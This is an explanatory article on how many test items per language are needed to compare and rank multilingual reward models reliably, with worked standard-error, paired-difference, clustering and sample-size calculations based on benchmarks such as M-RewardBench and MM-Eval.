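# How much evidence per language is needed to rank reward models reliably

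## What a per-language score of a reward model measures

A reward model scores or compares answers to a prompt. Developers use reward models to train language models to write the kind of answers that score highly. Reward models also pick the best of several answers, and operators use them to filter out answers below some score. Most reward models are trained on English data, although the language models they are used with serve speakers of many languages. Since 2024, researchers have published benchmarks that report a reward model's accuracy in each language, and readers use these tables to rank models and draw conclusions about safety. The tables usually have no error bars. The conclusions a score can support depend on how many test items it is based on and what those items are.

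### Three kinds of reward model

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *M-REWARDBENCH*, sort reward models into classifiers, implicit reward models and generative ones.

A classifier reward model is a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number, the reward r(x, y) for an answer y to a prompt x. It learns from pairs of answers that people have ranked. The usual training formula is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which turns two rewards into a probability that one answer beats the other:

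P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

Training adjusts the model so that the answers people preferred get a high probability of winning. Only the difference between two rewards enters the formula, so adding five points to every reward in Hindi would not change how well the model fits Hindi pairs.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on ranked pairs of answers without building a separate reward model, but the trained model can still be used to score answers, which makes it an implicit reward model. The reward for an answer y to a prompt x compares the answer's probability under the trained model π with its probability under the starting model π₀: r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], where β is a constant. Of two answers, the one whose probability rose by the larger factor counts as better.

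A generative reward model, often called an LLM judge, is a language model that reads the prompt and the answers and writes a verdict. Gureja and colleagues prompted theirs to give a short explanation and then the letter of the better answer. Other judges grade each answer separately, for instance on a scale from 1 to 5.

### From preference pairs to an accuracy

All three kinds can be scored on the same test. Each test item is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. In an invented Indonesian example, the user asks whether cooked rice left on the kitchen counter overnight is safe to eat. The chosen answer advises throwing it away because reheating may not destroy the toxins, and the rejected answer recommends heating it thoroughly. A classifier that gives the chosen answer 1.8 and the rejected answer 0.3 gets the item right. If it gives the rejected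 answer 1.9 or 9.0 instead, it gets the item wrong, and both errors count the same. An implicit reward model is scored the same way on its log ratios, and a generative judge gets the item right if it names the letter of the chosen answer.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model puts the chosen answer above the rejected one. A model that guesses scores 50%.

The measure uses only the order of two answers to the same prompt in the same language, so it can miss important differences in score levels between languages. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested eight evaluators on the same content in 23 languages and found that scores tended to be higher in low-resource languages, which have little text and few annotated datasets for training and testing models. One classifier, Skywork-LLaMA-8B, ordered 93% of English safety pairs correctly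 and 87% of Ukrainian ones. Both accuracies look respectable, but with a single cut-off for all languages, the model accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones, so using it as a filter would let far more through in Ukrainian.

### What the benchmarks contain

M-RewardBench has the same 2,869 preference pairs in each of 23 languages besides English. Gureja and colleagues built it from RewardBench, an English benchmark of 2,985 pairs. They translated the pairs with Google Translate, had people check the translations, and removed items that make sense only in English, such as a request for rhymes with "moon". Zhou and colleagues describe the benchmark as professionally human-translated, which contradicts its own paper. The pairs fall into four categories: 296 in Chat, 407 in Chat-Hard, 736 in Safety and 1,430 in Reasoning. German and Chinese each have 400 more pairs that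 test how well a reward model judges translations. The results table has 22 language columns, apparently because the count of 23 includes Chinese in two scripts.

Reasoning, which consists of mathematics and program code, makes up half of the pairs. Much of it presumably changes little between languages, so an overall score will understate differences that show up in conversation. The size of this effect depends on how the categories are weighted. Gureja and colleagues weight each subset by its number of prompts and then take a weighted average over the categories, but they do not specify the weights for that average. Chat contributes 10% of the score if the weights follow the pair counts, or 25% if the four categories count equally. The models in the published table date from 2023 and 2024, and *CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual preference training, reports that newer ones such as Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B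 outperform them.

Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *MM-EVAL*, object to wholesale translation, which can damage an answer enough to invalidate its label. Their core benchmark has 4,981 pairs in 18 languages, divided into five subsets that they built in different ways:

- Reasoning: a language model wrote 32 solutions to each mathematics question in the language of the question, and the pair consists of one right and one wrong solution.
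- Chat: replies that volunteers wrote and ranked in the OpenAssistant project. Son and colleagues dropped every language with fewer than 40 usable pairs.
- Linguistics: rhymes, homophones and alphabetical order.
- Language Hallucination: the rejected answer contains stray words from another language.
- Safety: harmful prompts and harmful answers, both machine-translated, against refusals that GPT-4o-mini wrote.

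Safety averages about 91 pairs per language covered and Chat about 63, but coverage is uneven. Safety has 89 to 93 pairs in each of ten languages, while Chat ranges from 40 pairs in Catalan to 97 in English. No language appears in all five subsets. The counts for English, Spanish and the four low-resource languages are as follows.

| Language | Reasoning | Chat | Linguistics | Language Hallucination | Safety | Total |
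|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 115 | 97 | 75 | 0 | 92 | 379 |
| Spanish | 152 | 92 | 75 | 192 | 0 | 511 |
| Basque | 0 | 0 | 0 | 166 | 93 | 259 |
| Galician | 0 | 0 | 75 | 0 | 89 | 164 |
| Swahili | 215 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 93 | 308 |
| Telugu | 222 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 222 |

A Telugu total on MM-Eval measures only mathematics, while a Galician total measures a mixture of word puzzles and refusals, so we can learn little about the two languages by comparing them. A sixth subset, outside the core, has 50 strictly parallel items in each of 122 languages, and Son and colleagues use it to compare the size of scores across languages.

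Newer benchmarks rely more on human judgment and are smaller. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected human preferences on 2,205 comparisons in seven languages. English has 1,242 of them, Urdu, Hindi and Yoruba 200 each, Norwegian 174, French 103 and Spanish 86. Each language other than English has only 19 or 20 instructions, and pairing five models' answers to an instruction yields up to ten comparisons. The counts for these languages therefore overstate the evidence, because comparisons that share a prompt and reuse the same answers carry less information than unrelated ones. Annotators could also declare a tie, and on safety they did so in 94.6% of cases. That leaves about 119 comparisons across all seven languages in which they judged one answer safer.

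*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark of 8,576 items in ten languages, or about 860 per language on average. Each item has one right answer among four, so guessing earns 25%, and a CARB score of 75% is not equivalent to a pairwise accuracy of 75%, where guessing earns 50%. Among the other resources that Mikhailov and colleagues list, MENLO has 6,423 pairs in 47 language varieties, roughly 137 each, and RECON has 500 ratings in each of six languages. *Lost in Translation* (2026) extends the approach to images with text, in 25 languages.

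It is unclear whether a high score on any of these benchmarks predicts a useful reward model. Son and colleagues had five reward models each choose the best of 32 answers to competition mathematics problems. The models' ranking on MM-Eval matched the results well (R² = 0.85), unlike their ranking on M-RewardBench, but five models are very few to conclude from. Zhang and colleagues used 17 to 20 models and also found only a weak relation between M-RewardBench scores and downstream results, though their tasks tested cultural knowledge, which M-RewardBench does not claim to cover. Gureja and colleagues, who built M-RewardBench, leave open whether its scores predict downstream performance.

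### Sampling error, with a coin

Testing a reward model on preference pairs is like tossing a coin to estimate how often it lands heads. Each toss is a preference pair, and heads means the model ordered the pair correctly. A model that guesses is like a fair coin. For example, a tester might toss a coin 100 times without knowing that it lands heads 60% of the time.

The tester gets 58 heads. The two-point difference between 58% and the true 60% is sampling error, which comes from which tosses happened to occur. In practice the true rate is unknown, so the sampling error of a single series is unknown too, but its typical size follows from the number of tosses. This is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the score that an unlimited supply of similar items would give. For a coin with heads rate p and n tosses, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), here √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or 4.9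 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many tosses.

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from the data by a method that, over many repeated series, produces ranges containing the true rate 95% of the time. It is commonly calculated as the measured score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 58 heads in 100 tosses, this gives 48% to 68%.

A significance test calculates how often a fair coin would produce a result at least this lopsided, which here means 58 or more heads or 42 or fewer. That would happen about 13% of the time. By convention a result is significant when this figure, the p-value, is below 5%, so 58 heads is not significant. But the coin is biased, and a tester who reported "no difference from a fair coin" would be wrong, because the series was too short to show the bias.

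A test's power, which can be calculated in advance, is the probability that it detects a difference of a stated size if that difference is real. With 100 tosses, a result is significant only if there are at least 61 heads or at most 39, and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time produces such a result in only about 46% of series. With 200 tosses, the power rises to about 79%.

The bootstrap is a way to compute an interval without a formula. The tester writes the 100 results on slips of paper, draws a slip 100 times, putting it back after each draw, and counts the heads. After a thousand or more rounds, the middle 95% of the counts run from about 48 to 68, the same range as before. The bootstrap isn't needed for a coin, but it is useful for quantities that have no simple formula, such as a model's position in a ranking. For example, Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Rank Reversal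 in Multilingual LLM Judges*, redrew their 55 test tasks 1,000 times to measure how well the rankings of six judge models agreed across eight languages.

The standard error of a benchmark score estimates how far the score is likely to be from the one the reward model would get on an unlimited supply of similar items. For the Hindi column of M-RewardBench, similar items are more RewardBench prompts machine-translated into Hindi. The model may score differently on questions that Hindi speakers actually type, and the standard error doesn't account for that difference.

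Another caution is that the "±" in published tables often measures something other than sampling error. In the MM-Eval results it is the spread between languages, and recomputing it from GPT-4's eleven per-language Reasoning scores gives the printed 3.7. The variance column in M-RewardBench is also between languages. *MR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) reports a standard deviation over five runs of the same model on the same items, for example 86.57 ± 0.06 for Qwen3-8B on M-RewardBench. The sampling error of that average is larger. By a rough calculation, its standard error would be 0.13 points if the results on all 66,000 or so translated pairs were independent, and 0.64 points if the model always got the 23 versions of a pair all right or all wrong. The actual standard error is somewhere between the two, at two to ten times the printed figure.

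### Six claims that people draw from the tables

Readers use per-language scores to support at least six kinds of statement:

1. A beats B in a language. "Model A is more accurate than model B in Turkish."
2. A is first in a language. "Model A is the best reward model for Turkish."
3. A is worse in that language than in English. "Model A loses accuracy when the conversation is in Turkish."
4. The order changes between languages. "Model A beats model B in Turkish, but B beats A in Spanish."
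5. A is best across languages. "Model A is the leading multilingual reward model."
6. A is safe enough in a language. "Model A recognises harmful answers in Yoruba well enough for use there."

The claim that A beats B in Turkish needs the least evidence. It concerns one difference, and both models are tested on the same pairs, so the pairs that both get right or both get wrong drop out of the comparison. The claim then depends on whether A is right clearly more often than B on the pairs where they differ.

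To rank first, a model must beat every rival, including the runner-up, whose score will usually be close. Luck also plays a larger part at the top of a table. If 23 identical coins, each with a 60% chance of heads, were tossed 100 times each, the best result would typically be 69 or 70 heads, 9 or 10 above the expected average. A test with enough items to compare two models named in advance may therefore have too few to identify the best model in the table.

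Comparing a reward model's score in another language with its score in English depends as much on how the benchmark was built as on its size. Parallel items allow a paired difference, computed item by item. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) uses 419 pairs from the English benchmark LLMBar in English, in Chinese and in a mixture of the two, and counts how often the verdict flips. On M-RewardBench, the English score should be computed on the same 2,869 pairs as the other languages, without the 116 that the translators removed. MM-Eval's totals can't support this comparison, however many items they include, because the tests differ between languages.

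Two models change order between languages if one leads in one language and trails in the other, and both differences have to be real. If the test for each difference has 80% power and the tests are independent, both will detect a real difference only 64% of the time. Mahmood and colleagues accepted a reversal between two judges only if the lead was significant in one language and the deficit was significant in another. They found reversals in 7 of 15 pairs of judges after correcting for the 15 tests. However, they chose the two languages in which each pair's reversal looked strongest, and the correction does not cover that choice. This hardly matters for their clearest case, in which GPT-4o led GPT-5.4 by 36 points in English and trailed it by 11 in Spanish, on a 100-point scale.

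"Best across languages" can mean that a reward model has the highest average score. Establishing this takes few items per language because evidence is pooled across languages, although parallel items add less evidence than their number suggests. The phrase can also mean that the model ranks first in every language, which is a separate claim for each language. On the CARB leaderboard, Qwen3-235B has the highest average, 76.5 against 75.9 for GPT-4.1, and ranks first in five of the ten languages. Anugraha and colleagues describe their own models as state of the art on multilingual benchmarks, which is also a claim about averages. Neither result helps much in choosing a reward model for Arabic. If "across languages" includes untested languages, the tested languages are themselves a sample, and ten or twenty languages is a small sample.

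The safety claim is different because it doesn't compare one model with another. It requires a minimum accuracy set beforehand and evidence from the safety items alone that the true accuracy is higher, so the lower end of the confidence interval must be above that minimum. Suppose a model orders 82 of 91 Safety pairs correctly, which is about the number of pairs MM-Eval has in Swahili. That result is consistent with a true error rate anywhere from 5% to 18%. Finding no significant drop from English does not help either, since a small test will usually find none. Zhang and colleagues conclude from high scores in CARB's safety domain that "current RMs are effectively designed for safety alignment", but that sentence doesn't specify what accuracy would have been too low. Even a large and well-planned test of pairwise accuracy would miss the cut-off problem that Zhou and colleagues found in Ukrainian,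 so a claim about a filter also needs acceptance rates, measured in the relevant language at the cut-off score the operator intends to use.

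## Computing the uncertainty of a score and of a difference

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n preference pairs is √(p(1 − p)/n), the same formula as for the coin. The table gives the standard error for a reward model that orders 76% of pairs correctly.

| Pairs | Where a benchmark has about that many | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,869 | M-RewardBench, one language | 0.80 | 74.4% to 77.6% |
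| 736 | M-RewardBench, Safety in one language | 1.57 | 72.9% to 79.1% |
| 91 | MM-Eval, Safety in one language | 4.48 | 67.2% to 84.8% |

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends printing the number of questions next to every score and the standard error in parentheses below it, so that readers can work out the confidence interval.

The formula is accurate if the pairs are equally weighted, independent and numerous enough. Each of these conditions fails somewhere in reward model benchmarks.

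### Scores that average over sections

An overall score on M-RewardBench probably doesn't weight every pair equally. Gureja and colleagues say they follow the evaluation configuration of the English original, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) describe in *RewardBench*. Within most sections, each pair counts the same. The sections count equally in the total, except for a fifth section of older test sets, which has half weight. The published totals fit this description. For example, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B scores 96.9, 76.8, 92.2 and 97.3 in the four main sections and 74.3 in the fifth, and the weighted average is 89.0, as printed. M-RewardBench has no fifth section, so its four sections almost certainly contribute a quarter each, which would give one Chat pair nearly five times the weight of one Reasoning pair.

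The standard error of such an average combines the standard errors of the sections:

SE = ¼ √(SE₁² + SE₂² + SE₃² + SE₄²)

If a reward model scores 76% in every section, the standard errors are 2.48 points for Chat, 2.12 for Chat-Hard, 1.57 for Safety and 1.13 for Reasoning. The equally weighted average of the sections has a standard error of 0.95 points. Plain accuracy over all pairs would have the same standard error with about 2,030 pairs. By this calculation, weighting the sections equally reduces precision as much as computing plain accuracy with about 840 fewer pairs than the benchmark's 2,869.

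A model's accuracy varies between sections, and the section where it is weakest can contribute most of the uncertainty in its average score. For ArmoRM on the English benchmark, the average of the four main sections has a standard error of about 0.61 points, and two thirds of the variance (the squared standard error) comes from the 456 Chat-Hard pairs. Adding more Reasoning pairs would hardly make that average more precise.

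The Reasoning section contains 447 mathematics pairs and 984 coding pairs, but AI2, the institute that maintains RewardBench, weights the two subjects equally. This can change a score a good deal. In the example results that AI2 prints with its code, the model beaver-7b-v1.0-cost orders 29.5% of the mathematics pairs and 63.8% of the coding pairs correctly. Its Reasoning score is 46.7% with equal weights, but would be 53.1% if every pair counted the same. It is unclear whether Gureja and colleagues kept this adjustment. The adjustment would lower the figure of 2,030 only to about 2,000, so it matters little for the standard error. Anyone who recomputes a published Reasoning score from raw results should still try both weightings.

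### Two models on the same pairs

To compare two reward models in a language, a tester needs the standard error of the difference between their scores. In an invented example, models A and B both judge 736 Safety pairs in Turkish.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 510 | 62 |
| **A wrong** | 38 | 126 |

A gets 572 pairs right (77.7%) and B gets 548 right (74.5%), a difference of 3.3 points.

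For each pair, count a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, and subtract B's result from A's. The outcome is +1 on 62 pairs, −1 on 38 pairs and 0 on the remaining 636. The average of these outcomes is the difference in accuracy, D = (62 − 38)/736 = 0.0326. Their variance is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. The squares are 1 on the 100 pairs where exactly one model is right and 0 on all the others, so their average is 100/736 = 0.136. This is the discordance rate d, the share of items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. The variance is therefore d − D², and the standard error of the difference is

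SE = √((d − D²)/n)

In the example it is 1.35 points, and the 95% interval for A's lead runs from 0.6 to 5.9 points.

A reader who has only the two accuracies might use the unpaired formula, √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which is correct for models tested on separate sets of pairs. It gives a standard error of 2.22 points and an interval from −1.1 to 7.6, which includes zero. With this formula, each model would need about 1,980 pairs to match the precision of the paired formula with 736.

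Pairing helps because reward models tend to fail on the same pairs. If the errors of A and B were uncorrelated, the discordance rate would be about 36% at these accuracies, and the two formulas would agree. In the example, the correlation between A being right and B being right on the same pair is 0.63. Miller expects positive correlations even between unrelated models and therefore calls the gain "free". He asks developers to publish the correlation for each comparison, together with the difference and its paired standard error.

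The discordance rate can't be calculated from two published accuracies alone. With 77.7% and 74.5%, it could be anywhere from 3.3%, if A gets everything right that B does, to 47.8%, if the models never fail on the same pair. The paired standard error would be between 0.65 and 2.55 points. Finding the actual rate requires item-level results. Lambert and colleagues released the scores behind their English leaderboard. For its successor, *RewardBench 2* (2025), in which about 70% of the prompts are new ones from real users, the Stanford AIMS Lab's public page lists item-level responses from 188 test subjects on 1,824 items. Both datasets can show how often reward models disagree in English, though the rate may be different in Turkish.

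McNemar's test (1947) turns the same table into a p-value. It leaves out the 636 pairs on which the models had the same result. If A and B were equally accurate, each of the other 100 pairs would be equally likely to favor either model. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 62 to 38 under that assumption. It is exactly 2.1% to one decimal place, so A's lead is significant at the 5% level. A common approximation divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum, (62 − 38)/√100 = 2.4, and compares the result with 1.96.

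The approximation is poor when few pairs are discordant. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a software library that switches to the exact calculation below 25 discordant pairs. With 91 pairs, the exact calculation will often be necessary. If 12 of the 91 pairs are discordant and split 9 to 3, the leading model is 6.6 points ahead, but p is 0.15. With five or fewer discordant pairs, no result can be significant, since even a 5 to 0 split has a p-value of 0.06.

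McNemar's test gives every pair the same weight, so it doesn't test the difference between two overall M-RewardBench scores, which are averages of four section scores. That difference is the average of the four sections' values of D, and its standard error is ¼ √(Σ[(d − D²)/n]), where the sum runs over the sections and d, D and n are computed within each section.

### One reward model in two languages

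The paired formula also works for a single reward model in two languages, provided the items are parallel. The rows of the table are "right in English" and "wrong in English", the columns are "right in Turkish" and "wrong in Turkish", and the discordance rate is the share of pairs the model gets right in only one of the two languages. Suppose a model gets 93% of 736 Safety pairs right in English and 87% right in Turkish. The standard error of the six-point drop is 0.88 points if every pair the model gets right in Turkish is also right in English, and 1.63 points if the model never gets the same pair wrong in both languages, so the drop would be significant in either case.

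Gureja and colleagues used Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, to measure how consistently models label the same pair in English and in another language. If κ was calculated from whether each verdict was right or wrong, the discordance rate is d = (1 − κ)(1 − c), where c = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) is the chance agreement for accuracies p₁ and p₂. With accuracies of 84% and 80% and a κ of 0.6, about 12% of pairs would be discordant.

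Items sourced separately for each language are not paired, even if a benchmark has the same number in each language. MM-Eval has 75 Linguistics pairs in English and 75 in Spanish, but an English rhyme has no counterpart among the Spanish ones. If a model scores 90% in English and 80% in Spanish, the difference is 10 points with an unpaired standard error of 5.8 points, so the interval runs from −1 to 21.

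### Pairs that share a problem

All the formulas so far treat the pairs as independent draws. When several items share a text or a problem, a model that fails on one of them is likelier to fail on the others. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. Miller corrects for it by adding a term to the squared standard error:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ is the result on item i, s̄ is the average over all items, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different items in the same cluster. If results within a cluster are unrelated, the products tend to cancel and the correction is small. If the results within a cluster always agree, each cluster counts as a single observation.

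The extra term can be large. Suppose a benchmark contains each question in ten languages, and a model with an average of 76% gets one question right in all ten. Each result is 0.24 above the average. If the ten results are treated as independent, they add 10 × 0.24² = 0.58 to the sum of squares. With the cross-products included, they add (10 × 0.24)² = 5.76, ten times as much.

Miller measured the effect of clustering on MGSM, a test of 250 school mathematics questions in ten languages. For an Anthropic model's score, the naive standard error was 0.86 points and the clustered one was 1.62, which is 1.88 times as large. The 2,500 items therefore estimated the average about as precisely as 700 independent ones would, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between results on two versions of the same question. The ratio was 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage,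 but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test, so the correction has to be calculated from each benchmark's own data.

The factor of 1.88 applies to averages across languages but not to a score in one language, where each question occurs only once. The standard error of Qwen3-8B's average on M-RewardBench lies between 0.13 and 0.64 points. It is about 0.36 points if results on translated versions of a pair are as correlated as Miller's MGSM results were. That correlation may not hold here, because it comes from a model that solved problems rather than judged answers.

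Within one language, the Reasoning section of M-RewardBench contains clusters of related pairs. Lambert and colleagues' paper on the original RewardBench lists 164 coding pairs in each of six programming languages (C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust). The 164 problems are the same in each programming language, so the 984 coding pairs form 164 clusters of six. M-RewardBench has 1,430 Reasoning pairs, one fewer than the original, so it includes nearly all of these coding pairs.

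The table shows the effect on a model that scores 76% everywhere. Mathematics and code have equal weights, and the last column also gives the four sections equal weights.

| Agreement between versions of a coding problem | Standard error of Reasoning (points) | Standard error of the overall score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 1.22 | 0.96 |
| As in Miller's MGSM data | 1.46 | 0.98 |
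| Complete | 1.95 | 1.03 |

Clustering can therefore make a claim about Reasoning unreliable, and a claim about code alone even more so, but it barely affects the overall score because code contributes only an eighth of it.

A comparison between two models needs the same correction, applied to differences. For each coding problem, the tester takes A's result minus B's in each of the six programming languages, subtracts the overall average difference from each, and adds up the six values. To get the paired and clustered standard error, the tester takes the square root of the sum of the squared totals, then divides by n. A bootstrap makes the same correction if it resamples whole problems, with all six versions, instead of single pairs. McNemar's test does not make this correction, so its p-values will be too small if the models' differences recur across versions.

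### Judges whose verdicts vary

A generative judge may give a different verdict when it reads the same pair again, because language models usually pick each next word at random from a distribution. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of test items, since some are easier for the judge than others, and a part from the randomness of the answers on each item. Averaging K runs per item divides the second part by K and leaves the first unchanged.

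Suppose a hypothetical judge is always right on 60% of pairs, always wrong on 8%, and right half the time on the remaining 32%. Its accuracy is 76%, and the standard error from one run on 736 pairs is 1.57 points. Averaging four runs per pair reduces this to 1.29, and no number of runs can bring it below 1.18. Miller's example has more randomness because each question's chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with one run, two runs cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

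The tester must first average the runs for each pair, then compute the standard error across the 736 averages. Treating the four runs of each pair as separate pairs, 2,944 in total, would give a standard error of 0.79 points, which is far too small because runs of the same pair are not independent.

Randomness also inflates the discordance rate. Two runs of the invented judge on the same English pairs would disagree on 16% of them. If 16% of verdicts also flipped between English and Chinese, that would show no effect of language. Counts of flips therefore need a baseline from repeated runs in one language.

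Some judges begin with the letter of the better answer and give no explanation. For these, the tester can use the probability that the model assigns to the correct letter as the score for each pair, which removes the random part. The judges in M-RewardBench write an explanation before the letter, so the tester can't use this method for them.

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of words is, can remove this randomness, but Miller advises against it unless the judge will be used at that setting. At temperature zero, a judge choosing between two answers is always right on a pair it used to get right 55% of the time, and always wrong on a pair it used to get right 45% of the time. In Miller's example this triples the variance between items, which repeating the judgments can't reduce. The average can change too. If the chances of a right answer are spread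 evenly between one third and 1, accuracy rises from 67% to 75% without any improvement in the judge.

The order of the two answers is another source of variation. Gureja and colleagues instructed their judges to avoid position biases, but an instruction can't guarantee that they will. A tester can run every pair in both orders and score it 1 if the judge is right both times, ½ if it is right once and 0 if it is never right. Suppose a judge scores 1 on 500 of 736 pairs, ½ on 119 and 0 on 117. Its average is 76.0%. The formula √(p(1 − p)/n) would give a standard error of 1.57 points, but it assumes every score is 0 or 1 and gives too large an error when some are ½. Dividing the standard deviation of the 736 scores by √736 gives 1.39 points. If the budget allows only one order, the order should be random across pairs but identical for all models and all translations of a pair. Otherwise, an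 effect of order can look like a difference between models or languages.

Classifier reward models involve no sampling, but their results can still change between runs. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* points out that small numerical noise matters more when a model's scores for chosen and rejected answers are close. The RewardBench code now records the average margin between these scores. When that margin is small, it is worth running the model twice before interpreting a small lead.

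### Few pairs or few errors

The interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results are approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this approximation fails on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%, simulated 200 tests for each accuracy at each of four sizes from 3 to 100 items, and counted how often the intervals contained the true accuracy. With 100 items, the nominal 95% intervals based on the theorem did so only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow on small tests.

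Bowyer and colleagues' average includes accuracies close to 0% and 100%, where the normal interval is least accurate, so the shortfall is smaller for a model near 76%. For a model that gets 69 of 91 pairs right, the normal interval is 67.0% to 84.6%, and the Wilson interval, which they recommend, is 66.1% to 83.5%. With 736 pairs, the endpoints of the two intervals differ by about 0.2 points at most, so Miller's preference for the simple formula is reasonable at that size.

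The trouble comes with high scores, which are common in safety tests. The Wilson interval contains every true accuracy from which the measured score p lies no more than 1.96 standard errors away, with the standard error computed from the true accuracy instead of the measured one. With z = 1.96, its ends are

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The exact interval, by Clopper and Pearson, uses binomial probabilities without approximation. It covers the true value at least 95% of the time and is usually wider than necessary. A Bayesian interval starts by assuming that all accuracies are equally likely, then updates that assumption with the results. After S right answers in n pairs, the accuracy follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + n − S, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. The table gives all four intervals for a test with 91 pairs.

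| Pairs right | Normal | Wilson | Exact | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 84.0% to 96.2% | 82.3% to 94.7% | 82.1% to 95.4% | 82.2% to 94.7% |
| 88 | 93.0% to 100.4% | 90.8% to 98.9% | 90.7% to 99.3% | 90.8% to 98.8% |
| 91 | 100% to 100% | 95.9% to 100% | 96.0% to 100% | 96.1% to 100% |

With 88 pairs right, the normal interval extends past 100%, and its lower end is more than two points above those of the other intervals. An operator relying on it who requires at least 92% accuracy would wrongly accept the model. With all 91 right, the normal interval has zero width, although a model with a true accuracy of 97% would get a perfect score about 6% of the time.

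The normal interval's reliability depends on the number of errors as well as the number of pairs. In the English Chat section, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM scores 99.4% on 358 pairs, which means two errors. The normal interval again extends above 100%, while the Wilson interval is 98.0% to 99.8%. The Wilson or Bayesian interval is a sensible choice for every individual score. SciPy, a standard Python library, computes both, and on large tests they are as precise as the normal interval.

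The uncertainty of a difference is harder to compute than that of a single score. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, every non-Bayesian method they tried for comparing two models on the same items gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests. Their Bayesian alternative draws many possible combinations of two accuracies and a correlation, weights each by how well it explains the results, and computes the interval for the difference from the weighted draws. It also gives the probability that one model is more accurate than the other, which a p-value does not. For a significance test on a small number of pairs, the exact version of McNemar's test is still safe, though conservative.

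Intervals are also too narrow when there are few clusters. Bowyer and colleagues found this with Miller's clustered intervals on small tests, where only a Bayesian model that allows each cluster its own success rate had the right coverage. This affects PRIMEAPE, whose 200 Yoruba comparisons come from 20 instructions. With the correlation from MGSM, they would be worth about 56 independent comparisons, but 20 clusters are too few to estimate the real correlation well.

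## How many preference pairs a comparison needs

Before collecting data, testers can rearrange the standard error formula to calculate how many preference pairs they need to detect a lead of a given size. The simplest version of this calculation covers one comparison, planned in advance, between two reward models in one language.

### From standard error to sample size

Suppose model A is truly more accurate than model B by δ. In repeated tests, the measured lead would scatter around δ, typically missing it by about one standard error (SE). A test at the 5% level finds the lead significant if it is larger than 1.96 SE. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie above a point 0.84 SE below the centre, so the test has 80% power if δ is 0.84 SE above the threshold:

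δ = (1.96 + 0.84) SE = 2.80 SE

The squared standard error of a paired difference is (d − δ²)/n, where d is the discordance rate. Leaving out δ² here adds only about eight pairs to the answer, whatever the values of d and δ. Solving for n then gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² d/δ² = 7.85 d/δ²

The table shows the number of pairs for 5% significance and 80% power.

| True difference | d = 0.1 | d = 0.2 | d = 0.3 |
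|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,850 | 15,700 | 23,550 |
| 2 points | 1,960 | 3,920 | 5,890 |
| 3 points | 870 | 1,740 | 2,620 |
| 5 points | 310 | 630 | 940 |
| 10 points | 80 | 160 | 240 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many pairs, while halving the discordance rate d only halves the number needed. The difference can't be larger than d, so if d = 0.1 and A leads by 10 points, A is correct on every pair where the models disagree.

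*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) simulated a case with d = 0.1 and a difference of 2 points. It found nearly 80% power with 2,000 items, which agrees with the 1,960 in the table. The exact version of McNemar's test needs roughly 2/δ more pairs, or about 20 more for a difference of 10 points and 100 more for 2 points.

The 1.96 in the formula comes from the 5% significance level. A 1% level raises it to 2.58 and requires 49% more pairs. Testing many models or languages at once requires a stricter level for each test, and so more pairs. The 0.84 comes from 80% power. Raising the power to 90% changes it to 1.28 and requires 34% more pairs.

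The tester should set δ to the smallest lead that would change a decision, such as whether to pay for the more expensive model. A lead measured in an earlier small test is a poor choice for δ because it can differ from the true lead. In the invented Turkish example, A led B by 3.3 points on 736 Safety pairs, with d = 0.136. A repeat test needs about 1,000 pairs if the true lead is 3.3 points, but 2,670 if it is 2 points.

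Miller gives a more general formula, which also covers judges whose verdicts vary between runs:

n = (z for significance + z for power)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ²

Here σ_A² is the average variance between A's runs on the same pair, and K_A is the number of runs. ω² is the variance, across pairs, of A's average result minus B's, with each average taken over many runs on the pair. For two classifiers, σ_A² and σ_B² are zero and ω² is d − δ². For two judges that are each run once on every pair, the three terms add up to d − δ². The simple formula is therefore Miller's formula for right-or-wrong results with one run per pair.

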